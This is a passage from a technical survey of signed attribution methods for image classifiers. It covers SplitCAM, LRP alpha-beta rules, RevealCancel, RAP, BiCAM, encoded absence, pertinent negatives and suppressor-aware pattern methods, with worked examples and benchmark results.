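*S* collects signals passing through units that are off in the original network, and it shrinks to zero as α approaches 0.5. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *S* and leaves ∇*f*. This explains why, as Zimmermann and Loho remark, the gradient maps of *g* and *h* look very similar. It also means that whatever a *g* map shows beyond the ordinary gradient has no effect on the logit when the picture changes slightly.

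### SplitCAM and SplitLRP

SplitCAM builds on LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies every activation by its own slope instead of using one average slope per feature map. LayerCAM ends with a ReLU, which SplitCAM leaves out:

SplitCAM = Σ_c (shifted slope)_c × *a*_c

The sum runs over the feature maps, and *a*_c can be either the original activation or that of the positive stream.

SplitLRP distributes the output of *g* backwards through both streams with the basic LRP rule. This gives each layer two sets of relevance, *R*⁺ and *R*⁻. Zimmermann and Loho suggest reading *R*⁺ as evidence for the prediction and *R*⁻ as evidence against it, and combine the two as *R*⁺ − *R*⁻. In the first leash example, this difference is 3 for the snout unit and −1 for the whisker unit, which are the correct contributions.

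The shift can spoil this result. Adding 10 to both activations of the whisker unit leaves the logit at 2, but the combined map becomes 3 and −11. For SplitLRP at layer 7 of VGG-16, the highest-scored pixel was on the object in 84% of pictures when scaling was used for stabilisation, but in only 70% when shifting was used.

Like the z-plus rule, SplitLRP multiplies a long chain of non-negative matrices, and it has a similar weakness. When Zimmermann and Loho gave the last three layers of VGG-16 random weights, the ranking of the pixels hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.999.

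The comparison of methods used 566 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, with layers and settings chosen beforehand on 50 other photographs. The pointing score in the table is the share of photographs whose highest-scored pixel is on the object. The pixel-flipping score measures how fast the logit falls as the highest-scored 20% of pixels are replaced with the photograph's mean colour, and a faster fall gives a higher score.

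| Method on VGG-16 | Layer | Pointing | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM | 26 | 0.938 | 1.590 |
| SplitCAM | 12 | 0.912 | 1.794 |
| SplitCAM | 14 | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| SplitLRP | 26 | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| LayerCAM | 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0.887 | 2.091 |
| Random map | – | 0.458 | 1.585 |

The SplitCAM map that is best at pointing is no better than a random map at finding pixels whose removal lowers the logit. A random map is a stronger baseline than it seems, because scattered changes can disturb a network more than a compact patch can, but LayerCAM and guided backpropagation do much better against the same baseline. The 0.938 also comes from absolute values, so it isn't evidence that SplitCAM's signs are correct.

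Varying α suggests that a moderate amount of *S* helps locate the object, even though *S* cancels out of the logit's gradient. A plain average of the slopes at layer 26 had a pointing score of 0.898 at α = 0.5, where *S* is absent. The score rose to 0.956 at α = 0.35 and fell to 0.401 at α = 0. Pixel flipping changed much less between the first two settings, from 1.527 to 1.448.

On ResNet-18 the gains nearly disappeared. SplitCAM scored 0.972 for pointing, compared with 0.971 for LayerCAM, and SplitLRP did worse than a random map at pixel flipping (0.697 against 1.067).

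Zimmermann and Loho also trained small digit classifiers that were built from the start as a difference of two convex networks, with the second network receiving the inverted image. One network responded to strokes that were present and the other to strokes that were missing. They could not establish this separation in the pretrained VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

### The alpha-beta rule

Splitting relevance at each unit needs no second network. The LRP alpha-beta rule distributes a unit's relevance once among the inputs that pushed it up and once, with the opposite sign, among those that pushed it down:

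*R*_i = Σ_j (α *z*_ij⁺ / Σ_k *z*_kj⁺ − β *z*_ij⁻ / Σ_k *z*_kj⁻) *R*_j

Here *z*_ij⁺ and *z*_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of what unit *i* contributes to unit *j*, and α is a constant unrelated to the α in SplitCAM. The shares within each group add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same if α − β = 1.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that, in a network that predicts a simple chaotic system, this rule systematically favoured states in which the predicted quantity was about to rise. The usual alternative is α = 2 and β = 1, which, according to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), lets a map show contradicting evidence. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends switching to this alternative if the user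 needs negative relevance or if the maps are too diffuse. The alternative worked well on CaffeNet, but the z-plus rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

Suppose three hidden units detect a snout, whiskers and sky, with activations 5, 3 and 4. A fourth unit weights them by 1, −1 and 0 and applies a ReLU, so its output is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2. It passes this straight to the dog logit, so it has a relevance of 2 to distribute.

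| Rule | Snout | Whiskers | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Relative attributing propagation | 1.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Every row adds up to 2, so the total can't be used to choose between them. In the third row, the snout gets 2 × 2 = 4 and the whiskers get −1 × 2 = −2. The whiskers would get −2 even if their activation were only 0.1 and the snout's were 2.1, because they are the only opposing input and the output would still be 2. The rule keeps the sign of the evidence, but β and the unit's output set the amount of opposing relevance. The strength of the opposing inputs affects only how they share that amount.

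### RevealCancel

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT with several rules for passing contributions through a network. Its simpler Rescale rule multiplies both positive and negative contributions by the ratio of output change to input change. In the example, with references of zero, this ratio is 2/2 = 1, so the rule gives the same result as basic LRP.

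RevealCancel instead measures what each group does by itself and what it does after the other. Let *p* be the total positive change from the reference and *n* the total negative change. For a reference of zero and an activation function φ with φ(0) = 0, the positive group's contribution is

½ φ(*p*) + ½ [φ(*p* + *n*) − φ(*n*)]

and swapping *p* and *n* gives the negative group's contribution. In the example, *p* = 5 and *n* = −3. The snout raises the output by 5 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes after the whiskers, so it gets 3.5. The whiskers change nothing if they come first, since the output is already zero, and lower it by 3 if they come second, so they get −1.5. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values of the two groups, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares the rule with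 alpha-beta because both treat positive and negative inputs separately, but RevealCancel has no constant like β for the user to choose.

The difference is most visible when the unit is off. With the snout at 3 and the whiskers at 5, the output is 0, so the alpha-beta rule has no relevance to distribute and gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives the snout 1.5 and the whiskers −1.5, so its attributions still show the evidence that cancelled.

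Shrikumar and colleagues use the minimum of two inputs to show why this matters. A network can compute it as

min(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

With *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 3, the minimum is 3, and gradient times input gives all of it to *x*₂, as if the network ignored *x*₁. At the ReLU, RevealCancel assigns 3.5 to *x*₁ and −1.5 to *x*₂, as in the table, which leaves 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for *x*₂. This seems a better account, since setting either input to zero would make the minimum zero.

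A rule that keeps cancelled evidence can also keep noise. If a unit is off because its inputs contain only noise, Rescale gives those inputs a score of zero, but RevealCancel may give them a nonzero score. On simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

On handwritten digits, using RevealCancel throughout the network worked best. For each of 1,000 pictures, the map for another digit was subtracted from the map for the original one, and up to 20% of the pixels were erased in order of this difference. The erasure moved the log-odds further towards the other digit with RevealCancel than with the other backpropagation methods, including integrated gradients. This tests signed evidence between two classes, so it is more relevant here than a test of whether the map covers an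 object.

### Relative attributing propagation

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, noticed that the alpha-beta rule often places positive and negative relevance on the same parts of an object. With α = 2 and β = 1, much of this relevance cancels, leaving a close mixture of both signs. Their method, RAP, avoids this by giving positive scores to strong influences in either direction and negative scores to weak ones.

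RAP begins near the output by converting the relevance into positive amounts that reflect the size of each contribution. At each later unit, it then does the following:

1. It distributes the unit's relevance *R* among the supporting inputs. In the example, the snout gets 2.
2. It gives the opposing inputs an additional positive amount, *R* times their share of the total absolute contribution. The whiskers get 2 × 3/8 = 0.75.
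3. It subtracts the excess evenly from all active units in the layer below. The excess is 0.75 and there are three active units, so each loses 0.25.

The result is 1.75 for the snout, 0.5 for the whiskers and −0.25 for the sky. The opposing input has a positive score, and the ignored input has a negative one. RAP maps use red and blue like other signed maps, so a reader could easily mistake a blue background for evidence against the class.

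RAP separates objects from backgrounds well. On ImageNet pictures with object outlines, its maps of VGG-16 had a mean overlap (shared area divided by the area covered by either region) of 62% with the true regions, against 56% for α = 1, β = 0 and 51% for α = 2, β = 1. Nam and colleagues also blacked out the 4,000 lowest-scored pixels in steps of 100. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that produce negative scores. This supports their reading of RAP's negative pixels as unimportant. It would be weak support for calling those pixels opposing evidence, because removing opposing evidence should raise the target's score.

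### BiCAM for vision transformers

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose BiCAM, a signed map for vision transformers. These networks collect information from all the image patches in a class token, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. In each attention head, every patch has a value vector *V*, which holds its content, and an attention weight *A*, which controls how much of that content the class token receives. BiCAM scores a patch in one layer as

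score = Σ_heads *A* × (*V* · *w*)

where *w* is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives. A patch with *A* = 0.3 and *V* · *w* = 2 gets 0.6, and one with *A* = 0.4 and *V* · *w* = −1 gets −0.4. BiCAM adds up these scores over the last two thirds of the layers and never removes negative values.

If *A* is the network's own attention, a layer's scores, including the class token's own, add up to the gradient times what the class token receives. But BiCAM first softens the attention by dividing its softmax inputs by 2, so this equality is no longer exact.

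Su and Luo tested BiCAM on a standard transformer, ViT-B/16. The table compares it with AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients. The removal score is the area under the curve when the lowest-scored patches are removed first, minus the area when the highest-scored patches are removed first. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target, AGCAM | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.281 |
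| Overlap with the target, BiCAM | 0.542 | 0.370 | 0.297 |
| Overlap of negative map with other objects, BiCAM | – | 0.259 | 0.114 |
| Removal score, AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| Removal score, BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

BiCAM beats AGCAM in every comparison, though mostly by a small margin. On VOC and COCO, whose pictures contain several kinds of object, the second row uses only the positive part of the map. On ImageNet it uses the whole map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and cut at 0.5, which may not be where the sign changes. If the scores run from −3 to 1, the cut falls at −1, so opposing patches that score between −1 and 0 count as part of the object. This may be one reason why only 59% of the area that BiCAM marked on ImageNet belonged to the object, compared with 83% for AGCAM.

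The third row assumes that the other labelled objects in a picture are evidence against the target class. Su and Luo show an example where this looks plausible. The map for "tusker" shows the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and the map for "zebra" shows the reverse. But the assumption, which DMBP's complementary metric also relies on, fails if the zebra raises the "zebra" score without lowering the "tusker" score.

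Su and Luo call the negative maps competitive with the older methods. This is hard to support on COCO, where the negative maps' overlap of 0.114 is the lowest reported for any method, although the other methods had the easier task of finding the target.

Fixed rules also limit what a negative value means. It marks a direction in which a tiny change would lower the class score, but does not show what would happen if the patch were absent. The two effects can differ when a network uses attention. Suppose a class token attends equally to two patches with *V* · *w* of −1 and −3. Their scores are −0.5 and −1.5, which add up to −2. If the first patch is removed, all the attention goes to the second and the total falls to −3, even though the removed patch had a negative score.

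The removal score covers the removal of all 196 patches in both orders, so it does not test the negative patches separately. The setting that best predicts the effect of removing patches also differs from the one that best locates the object. Dividing by 3 instead of 2 when softening the attention raised the removal score on VOC from 0.463 to 0.490 but reduced the overlap from 0.370 to 0.206.

*Seeing Why* (2026) tests negative pixels directly, in an optical and a quantum classifier whose maps add up exactly to the explained score. Deleting the 5% of pixels with the most negative evidence raised accuracy from 73.0% to 97.3% in the optical classifier and from 56.3% to 94.0% in the quantum one. Those maps explained the true class, so choosing the pixels required knowing the right answer. When the maps explained the classifier's own answer, deleting the most negative pixels never changed that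 answer and increased its lead. These results are much better evidence that negative pixels oppose a class than the pixels' overlap with another object, but they come from unusual classifiers and do not test BiCAM's signs.

Su and Luo also reduce each map to one number, the positive-to-negative ratio:

PNR = (sum of positive scores) / (size of the sum of negative scores + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The ratio was expected to change when someone alters a picture slightly to fool the network. On VOC pictures with at least two classes, three kinds of attack raised it by 0.46 to 0.79 on average. Ranking pictures by the change placed an attacked picture above a clean one about 80% of the time.

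The change in ratio is hard to use for detecting attacks because Su and Luo define it as the attacked picture's ratio minus the clean picture's, and someone checking an unfamiliar picture would not have the clean version. They also say they have not compared the ratio with dedicated detectors or tested it against attackers who know about it.

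## Evidence from what is not in the image

A classifier can gain confidence from something that a picture lacks. An Irish setter looks much like a Sussex spaniel, so a network might recognise the setter partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout. Suppose

setter logit = 2 × setter coat − 3 × spaniel snout

The logit is 6 when the coat has strength 3 and there is no spaniel snout. Adding a snout of strength 1 would lower the logit to 3, so the absence of the snout raises the logit by 3 compared with a picture that has one. Gradient times input gives 6 to the coat and 0 to the snout, the same score it gives an input that the classifier ignores.

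The missing 3 has no natural place in the map, because a map has entries only for pixels and no pixel shows a spaniel snout. A patch of grass in the corner doesn't activate the snout detector, and neither does the grey filling that replaces it in occlusion, so the grass gets a zero. If the filling were a spaniel's snout, the grass and any other piece of background would get +3 merely for not being a snout.

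A missing feature can get a sensible score if it has a fixed place and the reference contains it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies pressure recordings of the gullet, where a disease can show up as a dark area in place of the normal pressure wave. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives this area almost no attribution, because the image and the reference hardly differ there. Geiger and colleagues instead used a healthy version of each recording, produced by a generative network, as the reference. This reduced the share of the map's total attribution that fell outside the annotated diseased area from 85% with the black reference to 72%. With a white reference, which also differs from the dark area, the share was 88%.

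This is harder to do for the setter. Replacing the setter's snout with a spaniel's in the reference image would remove one feature and add another, and we could not separate the two effects in the score.

### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define encoded absence by an intervention. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation:

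activation with the concept < activation without the concept

A logit or any unit inside the network encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to a picture, with the rest unchanged, reduces the unit's response. For a logit, the concept is opposing evidence relative to the same picture without it. A unit doesn't encode a concept's absence just because it fails to respond to the concept. A fur detector may be inactive for a car, but it encodes the absence of cars only if adding a car to a picture of a dog reduces its response to the dog.

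The definition is broad. It includes any decrease, however small, and a concept can be any family of patterns that have the same effect on the unit, whether or not people have a name for it.

A negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some source of positive activation are enough to build such a unit. For example, if the coat input is 3, ReLU(coat − snout) is 3 when there is no snout and 1 when the snout input is 2. Without the coat, the output would be 0 in both cases because there would be no positive activation for the snout to suppress.

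The positive activation can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a bias. With a bias, the map can be blank. For example, ReLU(1 − snout) outputs 1 for both a picture without a snout and a black reference, so integrated gradients has no difference to distribute.

### The green-pixel network

Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to tell pictures with one green pixel from pictures with none. Each picture was black apart from 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple, and half also had a green pixel. The network had two layers with two channels each and no biases. It processed every pixel separately and then averaged the results over the picture.

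One first-layer channel came to respond to green and the other to red and blue. The "no green" logit had a positive weight for the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight for the green one. This logit averaged 0.22 on pictures without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when Hesse and colleagues inserted one. The ten or so coloured pixels therefore contributed about 0.02 each, while the green pixel contributed −0.33, about fifteen times as much in the opposite direction.

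On a picture without green, integrated gradients with a black reference divides the 0.22 among the red and blue pixels. This is correct, since those pixels raise the logit. But red and blue pixels are equally common in both classes, so the map shows only uninformative input that the network uses. It does not show that a green pixel would reverse the decision. Switching to a logit margin would not help, because the picture would still have no green pixel to score.

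### Maps of other pictures and inputs that minimise a unit

One remedy is to compute the map for a class on pictures of other classes, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution. The "no green" map of a picture with a green pixel gives that pixel a negative score. Similarly, a "setter" map of a spaniel photograph could mark the spaniel's snout as evidence against "setter". The computation is the same as for any other map, but the attribution method has to preserve signs.

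The other remedy, used by Hesse and colleagues, is to search for the inputs that lower a unit's activation the most. Researchers usually find out what a unit detects by looking for inputs that maximise its activation, but if the unit encodes an absence, those inputs leave out the concept in question. One way they find minimising inputs is to slide a window over many photographs and keep the patches with the lowest activation, measured before the ReLU to keep the negative values.

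A negative score on another picture does not prove an encoded absence, since gradients are noisy. In the skin-lesion experiment described below, the concept in question is a coloured patch. Even without a patch, the maps of malignant images had an average negative attribution of 927, and inserting a patch increased this to 1,469. The increase is the evidence here, and finding it required an intervention. (Inserting something into a photograph also covers whatever was there, so the intervention is itself only an approximation.)

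The amount of computation is another limit, because a full analysis needs one map per class for every image. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, that would be 50 million maps instead of 50,000. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that minimise a unit's activation, then computing maps only for the images those patches came from. In a trial on ResNet-50 with ten such images per channel, the average negative attribution was 178, against 112 for random images.

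### Pasting patches into ImageNet photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers encode absences. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 validation photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch, less than 5% of a standard input, into a random corner of each photograph and measured the unit's activation again. Random patches controlled for the disturbance that any pasted patch causes. The table gives the average activation over all units.

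| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced the activation by about two thirds, and random patches reduced it by a tenth. But the random patches don't control for selection. Hesse and colleagues chose the least activating patches because the same unit had low values on them, so some drop was expected. The experiment also shows that the effect is large and carries over to other photographs.

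The transformer result is weaker evidence. The transformer's class token hardly reacted to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation at any position in the image, which could well be the position of the patch.

Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. This definition is so broad that we would expect most units to meet it.

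Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But a patch that shows another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented every unit from rising above its original activation, the figures fell to 8.2% with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. So suppression alone changes some decisions, but most of the 84% probably came from the evidence the patches added.

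It is less certain what the units suppress. One ResNet-50 channel that was important for Border Collies had its lowest activations on patches associated with Leonbergers, another dog breed, which fits the idea that absences help to separate similar classes. However, for each channel they illustrate, Hesse and colleagues picked three patches by hand from the eight with the lowest activations, and the full sets were more mixed.

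### The coloured patch in skin-lesion images

A correction designed for features that are present in an image can miss a network's reliance on a feature's absence. ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, has coloured stickers in many pictures of benign lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found stickers in 46% of the benign pictures they retrieved and in none of the malignant ones. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training picture and to none of the malignant ones.

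The usual correction adds a penalty to the training loss for any attribution inside the patch, computed for the picture's own class. Only benign pictures have patches, so this penalises only the benign map. The network can stop using the patch to raise the benign logit and still use it to lower the malignant one. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised both maps:

loss = classification loss + λ × (size of benign map in patch + size of malignant map in patch)

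The two tests compare accuracy on pictures without patches (no bias) and on pictures with patches only on malignant lesions (inverted bias). The benign pictures are the same in both tests. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Correction | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Average, no bias | Malignant, with patch | Average, inverted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
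| Presence only | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Trained without patches | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 | – | – |

After the presence-only correction, the network looked nearly repaired on pictures without patches, but adding a patch to malignant pictures reduced its accuracy on them from 0.88 to 0.17. Penalising the malignant map as well raised the accuracy on malignant pictures with a patch to 0.43.

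Hesse and colleagues say that their correction removes the bias, because the corrected network matches the 0.81 average of a network trained without patches. This claim seems too strong. The corrected network still classified more patch-free pictures as malignant than the network trained without patches did, as expected if it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. It also still misclassified more than half of the malignant pictures that had a patch.

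Some of that last error may come from unfamiliar input rather than a learned shortcut. Nauta and colleagues retrained a classifier on real ISIC pictures after painting over the stickers with artificial skin. Inserting stickers into malignant test pictures still reduced the share it detected from 0.84 to 0.51. Painting skin over the same places had much less effect, so the stickers themselves caused the drop, possibly because they were unfamiliar to the network. Separating unfamiliarity from a learned shortcut would require the inverted-bias accuracy of the network trained without patches, which Hesse and colleagues do not report.

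The comparison between the two corrections is more reliable, since both networks saw the same training pictures. The difference between them also held when only half of the training pictures followed the biased pattern. In that case, average accuracy under inverted bias was 0.41 without correction, 0.46 with the presence-only correction and 0.64 with both penalties. On pictures without patches, all three networks scored 0.82 or 0.83, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

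### Pertinent negatives

An earlier method finds missing evidence for a single picture by adding things to it. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines a pertinent negative as a minimal set of features that must stay absent for the classification to hold. In one example, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 partly because the digit lacks a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

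To find such a line, the method searches for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

*c* × max(*z*_original − *z*_rival, −κ) + β × (sum of |δ|) + (sum of δ²) + γ × (reconstruction error)

Here, for the changed picture, *z*_original is the score of the original class and *z*_rival is the highest score among the other classes. The first term rewards a change of class up to a margin κ. The next two keep the change small and confined to a few pixels, and the last keeps the digit realistic by measuring how well a network trained on digits can reproduce it. The search can only make pixels brighter, so it can add strokes but not erase them, which avoids the problem with swapping a setter's snout for a spaniel's.

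Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from pixels with negative scores. A negatively scored stroke is in the image and counts against the 3, while the pertinent negative is a line whose absence supports the 3. The logit for 3 need not encode that absence, however, because adding the line could leave that logit unchanged and only raise the logit for 5. The pertinent negative shows that the margin between the two classes depends on the line's absence.

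The method works on these digits because a black pixel there means that nothing is present. In a photograph, black can be a dog's nose. Hesse and colleagues object that one could not tell whether the network was using the black pixels or the absence of something else. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested treating a colour picture's most common pixel value as empty. But *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by largely the same group, points out that changing an object's pixel values towards those of a brighter background makes the object disappear, although the method would count this as an addition.

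Luss and colleagues instead define addition using functions that measure concepts such as glasses or a moustache. The search may raise these measurements, but a penalty discourages lowering any of them, and a generative network keeps the face realistic. This extends pertinent negatives to colour photographs, but the search can add only concepts for which someone has supplied or learned a function.

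## Uninformative input that the model uses

Suppressors are pixels that are unrelated to the class but still get a score, often a large one, because the model uses them. For example, a patch of wall behind a dog can get a score if the classifier uses it to correct for the lighting. Missing features have the opposite problem, since they get no score because no pixel shows them.

### A suppressor in two inputs

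Suppose that dogs have light fur and cats have dark fur. Let *s* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *d* be the effect of the light, which is independent of the class. The classifier receives the brightness of a patch of fur and of a patch of wall:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, call *s* the signal and *d* the distractor. The best linear model has weights 1 and −1, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. The contributions are then:

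| Animal | Light *d* | Fur *x*₁ | Wall *x*₂ | Contribution of fur | Contribution of wall | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Dog | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The wall looks like strong evidence against a dog in the first row and like evidence for one in the second, where the fur seems to count against a dog. The wall's contribution is always −*d*, so its sign depends only on the light.

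If the fur stays at 5 and the wall drops to zero, the logit rises from 1 to 5. The wall is therefore opposing evidence for this model, relative to zero, but that doesn't make it evidence about the animal.

The network and the picture alone cannot rule out that conclusion. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can mean something completely different with other data. If the second input measured whiskers and had nothing to do with the light, a contribution of −4 could be real evidence for a cat. The best weights can also change even if dogs and cats look the same as before. They would be 1 and −0.5 if the wall reflected the light twice as strongly as the fur.

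### From weights to patterns

Stefan Haufe and co-authors proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014. Weights describe how to compute the output from the inputs. A pattern describes how the inputs vary with the output *ŷ*:

*x* = *a* *ŷ* + remainder

The remainder has to be uncorrelated with *ŷ*. Taking the covariance of both sides with *ŷ* therefore removes it and leaves

*a* = cov(*x*, *ŷ*) / var(*ŷ*)

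In the example, *ŷ* equals *s* and has a variance of 1. The fur's covariance with *s* is 1 and the wall's is 0, so the pattern is (1, 0). The same result follows from multiplying the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights. If the light has a variance of 16, this gives

```
| 17   16 |     |  1 |     | 1 |
| 16   16 |  ×  | −1 |  =  | 0 |
```

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more general version where the two inputs have separate but correlated noise. The best classifier's pattern is still exactly zero for the suppressor, but its gradient is not. Brain researchers use the same correction, which *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* explains with an example where the noise has the opposite sign in the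 first input. Both weights are then 1, so the suppressor looks just like supporting evidence.

The pattern depends on how well the model removes the distractor. A worse classifier with weights 1 and 0 ignores the wall. Its output, *s* + *d*, still varies with the light, and the pattern becomes (1, 0.94). The wall gets almost the same score as the fur, although it is uninformative and the model doesn't use it.

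### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A pattern of this kind is a single map for a whole dataset and a linear model. Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by computing a pattern for every unit. If a unit computes *y* = *w*ᵀ*x*, its signal is the part of *x* that varies with *y*. Before a ReLU, the weights only need to cancel the distractor when *y* is positive, because the ReLU blocks everything else. The pattern therefore comes from those cases:

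*a*₊ = (E₊[*xy*] − E₊[*x*] E[*y*]) / (*w*ᵀE₊[*xy*] − *w*ᵀE₊[*x*] E[*y*])

E₊ is the average over inputs that make *y* positive, and E is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that *w*ᵀ*a*₊ = 1.

Both methods then run an ordinary backward pass, but with the weights replaced. PatternNet replaces each weight with the matching entry of the pattern, which produces a colour picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the weight times that entry, which produces a signed map. For a dog in the example, the products are 1 × 1 and −1 × 0, so the map is (1, 0) regardless of the light.

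Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16 by subtracting each unit's estimated signal from its input and trying to predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder doesn't help predict the output. In the higher layers, the weights gave hardly better estimates than random directions, while the learned patterns gave much better ones. This is good evidence that distractors partly shape the weights in a real network. But the test used each unit's own output rather than the true class, so it doesn't show whether the finished maps leave out uninformative input.

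PatternAttribution also did best in a test that replaced the highest-scored patches of each picture with their average colour and measured the fall in the network's confidence. This result can't settle the matter either, because Wilming and colleagues prove that removing a suppressor makes the best classifier less accurate, so a map does better on such a test if it gives suppressors high scores.

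The signs may also be unreliable. Sixt and colleagues note that multiplying weights by a covariance matrix moves the patterns of different units closer to the direction in which the inputs vary most, so PatternNet maps tend to look alike whatever the class. They could not prove the same for PatternAttribution, but in their example, randomizing the weights of VGG-16's last layer mainly flipped the sign of the whole map. If only the overall sign depends on the last layer, the map can't show which regions support one class and oppose another.

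Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, found another weakness in a network that computes

*f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ + *x*₂)

If the signal is 2 and the distractor is 0.5, the inputs are 2.5 and 0.5. The output is 1, but the gradient is zero, so PatternAttribution gives both inputs zero. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives 1.25 and −0.25, so the second input gets a score even though it contains only the distractor. Schwarzenberg and Castle average PatternAttribution's modified gradient along the path that integrated gradients takes. Their formula gives 1.25 and 0 here. This correctly leaves out the second input, but the scores no longer add up to the output, because the distractor in the first input still contributes to its score.

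### How the XAI-TRIS images create suppressors

Checking whether a map leaves out suppressors requires knowing which pixels are suppressors. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple set of 8 by 8 pixel images for this purpose. The signal is two blobs on the left side, and the distractor is two blobs along the top. The signal and distractor overlap in the top left corner, so that corner works like the fur, while the blob in the top right corner works like the wall.

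Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made a harder benchmark from the shapes in the game Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the simplest version, a classifier has to distinguish a T near the top left corner from an L near the bottom right:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × noise

With white noise, every pixel has its own random value, so the pixels around a shape can't help to remove noise from the shape. For the correlated version, Clark, Wilming and Haufe blur the noise with a filter about 10 pixels wide, so a pixel just outside the T has nearly the same noise as one just inside it. The outside pixel is a suppressor because it contains only noise, and subtracting it from the inside pixel, which also contains signal, makes the shape clearer. A third version uses ImageNet photographs as backgrounds.

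Three other tasks are nonlinear. One multiplies the shape by the noise instead of adding them, and another moves and rotates the shape. The third, XOR, puts both shapes in every image, and the class depends on whether the shapes are alike (both bright or both dark) or one is bright and the other dark.

The correct answer is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. It comes from how the images were made, not from the model, and a later section discusses this choice. In the tasks with one shape in a fixed place, the correct answer includes the places of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The benchmark measures how far a map's scores would have to move to cover these pixels, and what share of the total score already lies on them.

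Clark, Wilming and Haufe tested sixteen attribution methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network. The methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors, and their maps for the same task could differ greatly between networks.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen developed PatternLocal to extend the pattern idea to one picture at a time in a nonlinear model. As Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe it, the method has two steps:

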